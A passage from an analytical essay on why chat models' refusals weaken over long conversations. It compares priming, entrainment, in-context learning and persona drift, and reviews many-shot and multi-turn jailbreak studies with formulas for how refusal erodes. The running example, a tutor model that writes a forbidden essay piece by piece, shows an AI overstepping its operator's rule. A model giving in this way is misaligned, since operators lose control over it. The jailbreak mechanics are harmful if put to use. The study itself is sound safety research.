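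There are other reasons not to rely heavily on these results. The outcome is participants' memory of a stranger, and no participant had to grant or refuse anything. Participants also started without an opinion of the student, whereas a tutor that has been told not to write essays starts with a rule. A person who misremembers the essay can't reread it, while a model processes the original request again with every reply. A slanted description can still influence how the model treats that request, but the original wording remains available.

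Typing instead of talking probably doesn't make much difference. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) replicated the effect in China, although negative audiences had more influence online and positive audiences had more influence offline.

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, even without a persuasive message or a trusted partner. In *Systematic review and meta-Analysis of the Evidence for an Illusory Truth Effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) estimate the increase at 0.43 standard deviations, based on 287 effect sizes in which participants had no cue to whether the statements were true. When participants later received feedback that a statement was false, repetition made them rate it as less true, by 0.90 standard deviations, though this estimate rests on only seven effect sizes. A conversation that keeps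 repeating "this is only a sample" might make that claim more believable. But the experiments tested whole statements, and a name like "the sample" is not a statement. The effect also depends on having met the statement rather than on having adopted anyone's wording.

### A foot in the door

The tutor's progression from outline to introduction to essay looks more like the foot-in-the-door effect, a finding about compliance named after a habit of salespeople. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one afterwards. In their first experiment, they made requests of 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California, according to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*.

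The foot-in-the-door effect appears to be real but smaller and less dependable than its fame suggests. In a meta-analysis of how past moral behaviour affects later behaviour, Ferguson (2024) found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations in foot-in-the-door studies that used requests to help others. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* notes that no later study has obtained an effect as large as the original. It also describes a direct replication from 2003, in which the technique worked in Ukraine but failed in Poland.

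Two explanations for why granting a small favour makes people more likely to grant a larger one depend on their having said yes, not on wording. A common explanation is commitment. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* explains that the first act has to feel free, justified only by goodwill, and that the person then tends to act in keeping with it. Self-perception theory holds that people look at what they have just done and conclude that they are the sort of person who does such things. If so, a more demanding first favour should have a stronger effect, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), an early meta-analysis, did not find this and judged the theory seriously flawed.

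A pupil who asked for an outline, an introduction and the rest without ever using the word "sample" should therefore benefit equally from the foot-in-the-door effect. A change of partner also distinguishes this effect from conceptual pacts. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had the same person or a different one make the second request, either immediately or two days later. Compliance was higher than in a control group in most of these conditions, so a new requester does not necessarily remove the effect.

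Even as a model of commitment, the foot-in-the-door effect fits refusals imperfectly. Ferguson's estimate of 0.44 comes from requests for help that people could feel good about giving, whereas a refusal weakens when someone does what they had reason not to do. In studies that measured bad behaviour after a good first act, Ferguson found that the good act made people somewhat more likely to behave badly (0.25 standard deviations), as though they had earned some leeway. Either commitment or this sense of leeway could explain why a tutor that gives a helpful outline later writes the whole essay, and neither requires the tutor to have picked up the pupil's vocabulary.

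### Who imitates whom

In mimicry experiments such as those by Rick van Baaren and colleagues (2003), people became more generous after somebody else imitated them. In a chat, the model does most of the imitating, as Blevins found with ChatGPT. These experiments therefore suggest that a pupil who hears the tutor repeat their word "sample" will feel more generous toward the tutor, and perhaps take a refusal better, but they give no reason to expect the tutor to give in.

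Mimicry could explain a weaker refusal only if imitating someone makes the imitator more compliant, which is a separate hypothesis. The saying-is-believing effect is closer to that hypothesis because the speaker who adapts to a listener is also the one who changes, but the change depends on trust in the listener and is limited to memory.

Users do converge with ChatGPT a little, so the mimicry effect could in principle work on the model, making it grant more to users who imitate the way it talks. This would differ from the tutoring case, where the shared word came from the pupil.

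## The competing explanations and what each predicts

There are at least seven possible reasons why a tutoring model would refuse to write an essay but later write "the rest of the sample". Only two of them depend on the word "sample". Each explanation requires several premises to be true, and it is easy to treat evidence for one premise as evidence for the whole explanation.

### Explanations that depend on wording

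According to the priming explanation, once the pupil's word "sample" is in the transcript, the tutor is more likely to write it too. A reply that talks about the sample reads like one from a tutor who supplies samples, so it will most likely continue with more of the sample rather than a refusal.

The first link is well supported. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave five models simple factual questions with and without other text in front, and compared the probabilities of the next tokens. Tokens from the added text became more probable answers, even when the text was a single word drawn at random. Putting "Promotion" in front of a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more probable answer. Without the added text, such tokens typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and adding it could multiply that by 10 to 100. Liu and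 Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models.

Both papers call this "contextual entrainment", but Niu and colleagues say it has no connection with the lexical entrainment that psycholinguists study. Priming is a better name because the effect doesn't depend on a partner.

The second link, from using the word to granting the request, has no such support. If words in a transcript become more likely to be used again, so do the words of the tutor's first refusal. Priming therefore predicts a weaker refusal only if the compliant wording appears more often, appears more recently or has a stronger effect than the refusing wording.

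Entrainment on a framing explains the weakened refusal only under two further assumptions. The first is that when the tutor adopts the word "sample", this creates something like a conceptual pact with the pupil, a shared agreement about how to describe the essay. The second is that the pact makes the rule against writing essays seem not to apply.

For this to work, a model must treat a word differently depending on who used it. Chat models can do so because the transcript they receive has markers separating the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that training teaches a model to treat the developer's instructions as authoritative and the assistant's text as an example of its own conduct, while the user's text may contain anything. But the user's marker identifies a role, not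 a person. Unless the transcript names its users, a pact with one pupil would carry over to any pupil who typed the next message.

Researchers who study multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user seeks refused content over several messages, often assume something like this explanation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model may already have accepted parts of the framing by the time the user's aim becomes explicit. The paper offers this as background and doesn't test it, since its experiments compare attack methods.

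### Explanations that need no shared wording

Users can conceal their intent by dividing a request into harmless-looking parts, which can get them what they want without any weakening of the model's refusals. A pupil could ask for an essay one paragraph at a time and paste the paragraphs together. If this is the whole explanation, the model should refuse a single request for the complete essay as reliably at turn fifty as at turn one.

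The repeated-tries explanation doesn't require any weakening either, only a constant chance that the tutor gives in at each attempt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) shows that chance affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, 20 times each, with no conversation history, varying only the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts. The chance of full compliance is lower than this suggests, because a change from a refusal to a partial answer also counted. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text.

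Zhang and colleagues found that fixing the number of turns and retries changed which attacks looked most effective, so a published attack success rate partly measures how many tries the attacker had. But a constant chance of giving in on each try can't explain the falling share of safe replies that Salmani and Lewis measured.

According to the persona drift explanation, a long conversation moves the model away from the character that training gave it. Refusing is part of that character, so refusals weaken. Unusually, this explanation predicts that refusals should also weaken on subjects the conversation never touched. A long talk about loneliness could make the tutor more likely to hand over an essay on the First World War. Researchers can check whether the model moves away from its character, separately from the rest of the explanation, by measuring its activations, as Lu and colleagues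 did.

The last explanation is that the model tends to produce replies consistent with earlier ones marked as the assistant's. The tutor has already supplied an outline and an introduction under that marker, and refusing to supply the next part would be inconsistent with them. This resembles commitment in the foot-in-the-door studies, but doesn't require the model to feel committed. If the explanation is right, a clear refusal should also make later refusals more likely.

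An experiment by Liu and Chu suggests that a model's earlier answers have only a limited effect on its later ones. They asked six models survey questions about values, then asked each question again with the model's first answer included in the prompt. On average, the models took the same side again 94% of the time when the first answer was supportive and 79% of the time when it was opposed. One model repeated its opposing answers only 53% of the time. However, nothing in the prompt marked the earlier answer as the model's own, so the experiment would not have detected a consistency effect that depends on the assistant's marker.

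### In-context learning from earlier compliance

The remaining explanation is that the assistant's earlier concessions serve as demonstrations of how it behaves, and that enough of them outweigh the model's training to refuse.

Part of the machinery for this is fairly well understood. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of them act as induction heads. If the transcript contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. As Niu and colleagues recount, this works even for sequences of random tokens, so the model can't simply be recalling phrases from its training data. (Word-level priming is different, because it doesn't need A to come up again.)

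This kind of literal copying would not produce an essay, because the tutor has written only an outline and an introduction, and the paragraphs that come next are not in the transcript. To continue the pattern, the model has to pick up something more abstract, such as "the pupil asks for a part and the tutor writes it".

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning amounts to inference over latent concepts. A concept here is whatever unseen thing could have generated the text, such as a topic, a task or a kind of speaker. Pretraining gives the model a stock of concepts, and the context makes some of them more probable than others:

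$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)\,dc, \qquad p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ is the reply and $c$ is a concept. The prior $p(c)$ is how probable the concept was before the conversation, and $p(x \mid c)$ is how probable the context is given that concept. In the tutoring case, one concept might be a tutor who keeps to the school's rule, and another might be a tutor who writes whatever the pupil asks for, as long as the pupil asks for it in small enough pieces. Both tutors would supply an outline, but only the second is likely to write the introduction, so the second concept becomes more probable once the introduction is in the context.

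**The many-shot result.** The best-known evidence that examples can overcome refusal training dates from 2024. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, varied the number of demonstrations in which an assistant complied with requests that the model would normally refuse. They then measured how often the model answered a new request of that sort, and how probable a particular harmful answer was. With 5 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 still behaved as trained on the tasks they tested. With 256 it consistently did not. The average results followed a power law:

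$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n)] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures how improbable the harmful reply is after $n$ demonstrations. It starts at a level set by $C$, falls at a speed set by $\alpha$, and levels off at $K$. The first few demonstrations lower it the most, but a reply that starts out extremely improbable can remain rare even after many demonstrations.

Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form for harmless tasks such as trivia questions. This is partly why *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. But many processes follow power laws, so a shared curve is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism. I find the results on topics more telling. Demonstrations drawn only from requests about discrimination did not get the model to help with deception, while demonstrations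 from a wide range of other topics did. Inference over concepts would predict this, because narrow examples fit an assistant that complies with only one kind of harmful request, while varied examples fit one that will answer anything.

The models in that study are now several generations old. Dai and Patel (2026) found in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* that at least one newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, rarely complied even after 128 demonstrations.

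**The belief-dynamics model.** *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns the two ideas into a formula that predicts behaviour. It covers only a target concept $c$ and its opposite $c'$. The odds of $c$ after $N$ examples are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so their logarithms add.

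If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. To match the power law, they let each further example count for less. If the $n$th example adds about $A n^{-\alpha}$, the first $N$ together add about $\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}$. Writing $\gamma$ for the constant in front and $b$ for the log prior odds gives

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

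and the probability of behaving in line with $c$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}$$

The full model has one more term, $a \cdot m$, for activation steering, which adds a vector to the language model's activations to push it toward or away from a concept. Without steering, $m$ is zero, so the term disappears.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that the prior odds that a model will comply are 1 to 1,000, so $b = \ln(1/1000) \approx -6.91$, and that $N$ examples of compliance provide evidence of $1.2 \times N^{0.6}$.

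| Examples ($N$) | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 4.18 | −2.73 | 6% |
| 16 | 6.33 | −0.57 | 36% |
| 32 | 9.60 | 2.69 | 94% |

The probability passes one half between the 18th and 19th examples, though nothing special happens at that point. The first example is the most informative and more than triples the odds, but it raises the probability only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The 17th increases the odds by only about a quarter, yet it raises the probability from 36% to 42%. So a refusal that seems to collapse suddenly may have been weakening steadily from the start.

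With the same numbers, the effect of safety training depends on what it changes. Lowering the initial odds of a harmful reply tenfold, to 1 to 10,000, moves the halfway point only from about 18 examples to about 30. Halving the weight of each example instead moves it to about 59. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made roughly the first change. Harmful replies became less probable at the start, but the model learned from demonstrations just as quickly.

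Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the attack that end in a proper refusal. This flattened the curve, in some cases completely. After 48 demonstrations on one set of harmful questions, two AI judges rated 98% of the retrained model's replies appropriate, compared with about 55% before retraining. The retrained model learned an unrelated pattern from examples as well as the original did, so learning from bad precedents seems at least partly separable from learning in general.

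Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that safety training discourages: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used a dataset of 1,000 statements and asked the model whether it would say them. They put up to 128 of these questions in the transcript, answered as the persona would, and measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B would answer the next one the same way. They fitted the formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98.

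Three other models gave similar correlations. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, began to match the personas after only a few examples. The formula also predicted where each curve would cross one half, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These fits are impressive, but they show that the formula has the right shape, not that the model performs Bayesian inference. The formula has four adjustable numbers, and Bigelow and colleagues fitted them to average behaviour, which is smoother than behaviour in single runs. The held-out data also came from the same personas. More importantly for safety drift, the examples were separate yes-or-no questions that all pointed the same way, whereas a real conversation is a continuing exchange that often mixes refusals and concessions.

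Real conversations also tend to contain few examples. The tutor made two concessions before writing the essay. With the invented numbers above, two examples would raise the probability of complying to only 0.6%, which is too low to explain why the tutor complied. If the prior odds were 1 to 10 instead, the same two examples would raise the probability to 38%. So in-context learning can explain a quick switch from refusing to complying only if the refusal was weak to begin with or each concession is strong evidence. The refusal may well be weak when the tutor's only reason to refuse is the school's instruction. A weak refusal is less plausible for a request that the model was specifically trained to refuse.

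### Are priming and in-context learning rivals?

Priming is one kind of in-context learning, which covers the effects of earlier text in general. If "sample" in the transcript makes the tutor more likely to write "sample", that is both priming and in-context learning. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) treats the priming of sentence structure as a simple form of in-context learning, with the earlier sentence as the demonstration.

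One explanation of priming in people is lingering activation. Another is that people learn from their prediction errors, so a surprising sentence changes their expectations more than an unsurprising one. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports that rarer structures prime language models more strongly, as the second explanation predicts.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, tried to separate the two in models from the Llama family. They recorded the activations that priming sentences left behind, averaged them into a vector, and added the vector to a fresh run that contained no priming sentence. The models then favoured the primed structure, much as though some activation had lingered. But surprising sentences no longer had the larger effect. Lingering activation thus seems able to produce ordinary priming,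 while something closer to learning produces the rest. (The conclusion holds only for vectors extracted in this way, as Zhou and colleagues point out.)

Inside a model, priming is an effect, and in-context learning is the process, or family of processes, that produces it. They are still competing explanations of weakened refusals because they differ on what the model picks up from the conversation. The priming explanation is that the model picks up words, while the in-context learning explanation is that it picks up the practice of granting requests, and would do so even if every request used different words.

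There is some evidence that larger models are less prone to copying words from the context but better at learning from precedents in it. In most of the comparisons by Liu and Chu, larger models were less inclined to repeat a sentence from the context. In the Qwen3 family, the boost to an opinion statement's average log-probability per token fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest. However, the context had more influence on other sentences about similar topics in larger models. Anil and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from demonstrations. If a single process caused both copying and learning from precedents, the two should have changed in the same direction. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differed, and the tendency to repeat false statements rose slightly with size. Still, it gives some reason to expect that word-level priming matters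 less than learning from precedents in the largest models.

In-context learning might also produce entrainment. Pupils presumably say "sample" to strict and lenient tutors alike, but a strict tutor is less likely to adopt the word. The tutor's use of it is therefore evidence, in the formula's sense, that this is a transcript in which the tutor writes the essay. A model could infer this without anything like a pact, so finding that refusals weaken once the assistant has adopted the user's word would not distinguish the two explanations. A better test would keep the assistant's replies the same and vary which user had used the word.

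### Tests that could separate them

Experiments that change the role markers have given conflicting results. Anil and colleagues swapped the user's and assistant's markers in their demonstrations, and the model learned from them just as fast. The demonstrations lost much of their effect when Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the real markers with invented ones, and the share of appropriate replies to one set of harmful questions rose from about 55% to 99%. The two researchers suspect that their small model partly failed to recognise the invented markers as dialogue. Both experiments changed the role attached to a message but not which user was speaking, so they bear more on consistency than on entrainment.

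Precedents can be benign, where the assistant grants a harmless request, or harmful, where it grants one it should refuse. Dai and Patel describe three possibilities: only the total number of granted requests matters, only the number of harmful ones matters, or both matter but differently. If a model simply learns that the assistant complies, both kinds of precedent should weaken refusals equally. If it infers what sort of assistant gave the earlier answers, harmless ones should weaken refusals little, or even be evidence that the assistant is careful.

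The simplest version of the belief-dynamics model contains only the number of examples, so it predicts that their order has no effect. Dai and Patel found a strong advantage for recent examples, which the model needs an extra term to explain.

None of the seven explanations predicts that irrelevant text will weaken a refusal just by making the conversation longer. If irrelevant text does have this effect, a more likely cause is that training on short prompts generalises poorly to long ones, or that an instruction at the start loses influence.

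The most direct test of entrainment is whether models adopt a user's term and still refuse. If they repeat the term only because of priming, they could easily do both. If adopting the user's framing weakens refusals, models that adopt it should tend to comply more often, even when users are equally persistent.

| Explanation | Who said the words | Benign or harmful precedents | Order | Neutral length | Wording copied without compliance |
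|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level priming | Makes no difference | Matter only through their wording | Recent words count most | No weakening; earlier words may fade | Common |
| Entrainment on a framing | Strongest when this user and the assistant share the term | Matter only if they establish the framing | Adoption must precede the request | No effect while the framing stands | Uncommon once the assistant adopts the framing |
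| In-context learning from compliance | Matters if it changes what the example shows about the assistant | Harmful ones count more; benign ones may help or hinder | No effect in the simplest model | No effect | Possible, as is compliance without copying |
| Consistency with own replies | Only the assistant's replies count | Earlier concessions of the same kind count most | Small concessions should come before large ones | Little effect | Possible if the assistant has conceded nothing |
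| Persona drift | The user's messages can be enough | Ordinary helpful exchanges should preserve refusals | Depends on where the conversation has moved the model | No effect unless the topic shifts the persona | Possible while the persona holds |
| Concealed intent | The user's division of the request matters | Harmless-looking pieces are enough | The revealing piece works best last | May make the pieces harder to connect | No particular prediction |
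| Repeated tries | Makes no difference | No effect | No effect | No effect without further attempts | No particular prediction |

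## Measurements of convergence in models' wording

Word-level priming and entrainment on a framing both require a model to adopt its user's language. Researchers have measured how much models do this, but never together with refusals, so their results can support the claim that models adopt users' language but not the claim that this weakens refusals.

### Taking over half a conversation

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one side of about 2,700 conversations between people, drawn from everyday dialogues by English learners, film scripts and radio interviews. A model received at least the first five turns, then wrote the sixth, the eighth and so on. The original speaker's reply at the same point serves as the human baseline. A random turn from another conversation in the same collection serves as the baseline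 for similarity that arises by chance.

The models came from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with four sizes from each, and ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each size came in two versions, one only pretrained and one also instruction-tuned.

For length and for function words, Blevins and colleagues scored the similarity of a reply to the turn before it as

$$S = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values for the two turns. A ten-word reply to a thirty-word message scores $1 - 20/40 = 0.5$, and a reply of equal length scores 1. For function words, $a$ and $b$ are how often each turn uses a class of words such as articles or negations, and the overall score is the average of nine classes. The other two measures are simpler. One is the overlap in proper nouns between the reply and the previous turn. The other is the share of the reply's tokens that are new, meaning absent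 from the previous turn, so a low share indicates convergence.

Pairing each of the 16 models with each of the three collections gives 48 combinations. The table shows how many of these had model replies that converged significantly more than the comparison replies did.

| Measure | More than random turns | More than the human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 (81%) | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| Function words | 44 of 48 (92%) on average | 5 to 27 of 48, depending on the class |
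| Proper nouns | 48 of 48 (100%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| New tokens | 41 of 48 (85%) | 38 of 48 (79%) |

Models converge more consistently than people, and often to a greater degree. Human replies converged more than random turns did on proper nouns and new tokens in all three collections, but on length only in the everyday dialogues. The film characters converged more than chance on only one class of function words, perhaps because a screenwriter wrote both sides.

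Some of the convergence beyond the human level is probably not adaptation. The largest pretrained Llama model used too few quantifiers (words like "some" and "many") whatever the other speaker had said. Only 27% of the turns it answered contained one, so it often matched them by leaving quantifiers out. The length results for the radio interviews are also hard to interpret, because the experiment cut replies off at 40 tokens and the average turn in those interviews was longer.

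Instruction tuning mostly reduced convergence, and the tuned Gemma models converged least. They had their own habits of wording, which changed little in response to the other speaker. In 47% of its replies, the largest one used more conjunctions than the person it had replaced. The exception was proper nouns, which pretrained models repeated about as often as people did and instruction-tuned models repeated more often. Training a model as an assistant thus seems to make it imitate style less and repeat names more. The finding about names is more relevant to "the sample", although "sample" is a common noun.

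On most measures, a model's first reply also resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it had replaced more than those of the speaker it was answering. The same was true of the human replies. The consistency explanation requires something like this tendency to continue in the manner of one's own side of the transcript. But the result concerns style, and a person had written the earlier turns.

### Real chats

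Blevins found the same tendency in real ChatGPT conversations, which are more typical of an assistant's work than continuing a film script. On the measure described earlier, ChatGPT scored 0.068 for function words in English, about twice its users' score, and 0.442 for common nouns. The noun score means that a reply was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to contain a given noun if the user had just used it. ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages, and its noun score was at least three times theirs in each.

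Much of this repetition, as with people, comes from talking about the same thing. Because the model repeats nouns so readily, a single repeated noun is weak evidence that it has accepted anything. The tutor, for example, would probably have repeated the pupil's word "sample" even while refusing.

Negation had the highest score of any class of function words, at 0.213. The score covers every use of negation, including a user's complaint that some code doesn't work and a reply about why it doesn't, so it doesn't measure refusals in particular, even though they are full of words like "can't" and "not".

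ChatGPT's rate of convergence did not rise consistently over the conversation. Some languages showed an upward trend, others a downward one, and most of the changes looked like noise. In the conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied, by contrast, the share of safe replies was still falling long after the sixth reply. If a model responds to its user's latest wording about as strongly at the start as later on, the strength of that response can't explain a continuing decline. The accumulated wording still could. (The chats were also short, with at most ten exchanges.)

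A chat model may repeat a user's words without changing the kind of sentence it writes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, measured the complexity of each side's sentences, using features such as the distance between grammatically linked words. They divided each conversation into eight phases and checked whether the gap in complexity between the two sides narrowed. In conversations between people, it narrowed more often than it did after the researchers shuffled the turns. In conversations between people and models, none of the individual measures showed significant convergence, though a comparison of all of them together found a pattern.

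### A word from nowhere

Human convergence on names depends partly on the partner, but models can converge on a word without one. Niu and colleagues put the random word "Promotion" in a prompt and found that it became a more probable answer to a question about mangoes. They also looked for the model components responsible for this effect.

They trained a set of on-off switches for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B to find the smallest group whose removal would stop earlier text from distracting the model. For questions about capital cities, this group had 36 heads. In one example, the context gave Moscow as the capital of Germany and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's candidates for the next token. With the 36 heads switched off, the two words fell to 53rd and 68th, and the correct answer stayed first. Across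 all test questions on capitals, the distracting word from the context had an average rank of 1,757 when the context was absent and 38 when it was present. Switching off the heads moved the average back to 1,290.

With the same heads switched off, Llama could still learn from examples in its input, which bears on whether priming and in-context learning are separate inside a model. Given five examples of a translation task, it had the right answer among its top three candidates 97.2% of the time, compared with 98.6% with the heads on. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads have little to do with in-context learning in general.

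The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because each kind of question had its own set of heads, from 30 for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products. Switching off the heads for capital cities may therefore also have left word-level priming in translation intact. A fairer test would be to switch off the heads that make a model repeat words in one task and check whether the model can still learn from examples in that task.

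False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. A statement that bananas are green inside raised the models' probability for "green" more than a statement that bananas are white inside raised it for "white". So although any word can have an effect, the size of the effect depends on how the word fits the model's existing predictions.

### Surprising sentences

The same is true of sentence structure. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, published in 2024, tested fairly small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and Mistral, on the two structures that Branigan's participants chose between. One is "gave the boy the ball" and the other is "gave the ball to the boy". The measure of priming was

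$$PE(X) = \log P(T^X \mid P^X) - \log P(T^X \mid P^Y)$$

Here $T^X$ is a target sentence with structure $X$, $P^X$ is a preceding sentence with the same structure, and $P^Y$ is a preceding sentence with the other structure. A positive score means that the target became more probable after a sentence with the same structure.

When the two sentences shared no words, not even "the", priming was uneven. Depending on the model, only 26 to 38% of the items showed priming for both structures, and "gave the boy the ball" benefited much more than "gave the ball to the boy". Priming was stronger and more even when the sentences shared words. Shared verbs have this effect on people too, but *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* found that shared prepositions were also among the strongest predictors of priming in models, whereas they have made no difference in experiments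 with people. Some of what looks like imitation of structure in a model is therefore repetition of small words, which is similar to what Healey and colleagues found in human conversation.

Priming was also stronger when a sentence was surprising, meaning that it used the structure its verb appears in less often. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect. It is hard to explain by lingering activation, since there is no obvious reason why a rarer pairing of verb and structure should leave more activation behind than a common one.

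It is easy to explain if the model learns from its errors. In their work on verb bias, Zhou and colleagues define the error as

$$e = b_v - s$$

where $b_v$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model prefers the version with "to" for the verb $v$, and $s$ is 1 if the sentence used that version and 0 if it did not. Suppose a verb has a bias of 0.9. A sentence with "to" is what the model expected, and the error is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. A sentence without "to" gives an error of 0.9. A learner that adjusts in proportion to its error will move nine times as far after the second sentence, in the opposite direction.

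The vectors that Zhou and colleagues extracted from priming sentences contained each verb's bias, although they produced ordinary priming without the inverse frequency effect. When the researchers reversed the bias inside the vectors, the relation between verbs and priming also reversed. When they gave all 22 verbs the same bias, the differences between verbs disappeared. The models were therefore using the bias, but not in the way error correction requires, because a verb that favours "to" pushed the model further toward "to" whichever structure the sentence had used.

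The vectors also contained something like the error $e$. Editing it shifted the models' preferences by graded amounts in the direction error correction predicts, but only in vectors from the middle and later layers. The vectors apparently contain the information needed for learning from error, but adding one to a fresh run doesn't combine that information as reading the sentence does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the missing part may resemble a temporary change to the model's computation, which no single added vector can reproduce.

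These results do not prove that models correct errors as they read. Human writing also shows the inverse frequency effect, so a model could have learned the pattern from its training data. Bayesian inference, the other leading account of in-context learning, also gives a surprising observation more weight than an expected one. The effect is stronger evidence against lingering activation alone than for any particular kind of learning.

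If models responded to conduct as they do to grammar, a single concession from an assistant that normally refuses would affect what it does next more than another refusal would. That would help explain how a few small concessions could outweigh firm refusals at the start of a conversation. However, refusing a request is very different from choosing a phrase such as "gave the ball to the boy", and the grammar experiments do not directly support this explanation.

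### Developing a shorthand

People who refer to the same thing repeatedly tend to repeat each other's words and drop unneeded ones. Hua and Artzi give the example of a patient who first asks a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle" and a week later asks for "my back meds". Psychologists study this with reference games, in which a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The players do this repeatedly with the same pictures.

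*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models in six-round games with four similar pictures. As speakers, none of them developed a shorthand. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions in later rounds and kept introducing new words, while two open models mostly repeated their first descriptions. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages when told to be brief, but still changed the wording from round to round. They behaved like people only when the instructions gave the whole procedure, including reusing words from earlier descriptions and then keeping to the shortest version.

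The models did better as listeners. When the pictures appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude identified every picture correctly by the end, about as well as people did. Without the history of the game, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last, as the human speakers' descriptions got shorter. The earlier exchanges clearly helped, but the pictures kept the same labels throughout, so a model could have matched each new description to an old one without considering the picture.

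In the tutoring case, how the tutor understands the pupil's wording may matter more than how it chooses its own, because the pupil supplied the shorthand. A tutor that understands "the rest of the sample" has presumably connected the phrase with the essay the pupil first asked for. It needs that connection to write the right essay, and would also need it to refuse. Following a partner's shorthand therefore doesn't imply losing track of what it stands for.

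*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) replaced the pictures with names of everyday objects, such as "dustpan", which the speaker had to describe without using the name. Several leading models still formed no conventions, so the failure to shorten was not limited to pictures. The comparison makes people look slightly better than they otherwise would, because the researchers excluded 35.5% of their human speakers for being inconsistent. Some of them had apparently thought they were supposed to vary their descriptions.

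Models can learn to shorten repeated references. Hua and colleagues collected examples from 2,000 television scripts of characters referring back to something in fewer words, and trained open models to prefer the shorter wording. These models then shortened their messages by up to 26% over a game, although they had never trained on such games. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes training models on reference games so that they adapt to earlier exchanges with a person. As its title suggests, the training considers both whether the listener understands and how long the message is. Ordinary chat training gives a model little reason to use fewer words, so models may fail to develop a shorthand more because they lack an incentive than because they lack the ability.

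### The same words with a different partner

Shortening alone would not show that a convention is specific to a pair. The most direct test so far of whether conventions are pair-specific is *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which had 45 pairs of GPT-5 models play a game with abstract shapes and compared them with 42 pairs of people. One player described a shape on a board of 20 pieces, the other had to find it, and they swapped roles after each success.

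GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of rounds and people in nearly all of them. But by the later rounds, people were using only about 30% as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5 was still using about 90% as many. People came up with names like "the batman", whereas GPT-5 wrote descriptions like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

To test whether the shared wording depended on the partner, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by matching a round from one game with a round from another in which different players described the same shape at about the same stage. Both speakers in an artificial pair have experience describing the shape, but not with each other. If a pair's wording comes from its shared history, the speakers' wording should overlap less in artificial pairs than in real ones.

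Among people, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, and the odds of this were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial pairs contained a shared expression. Two copies of GPT-5 that had never interacted therefore used the same expressions about as often as two that had been playing together.

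The gap between real and artificial human pairs is probably somewhat inflated. Real pairs played 78 rounds on average, while artificial pairs had only about 10, so there were fewer chances for both partners to use the same expression.

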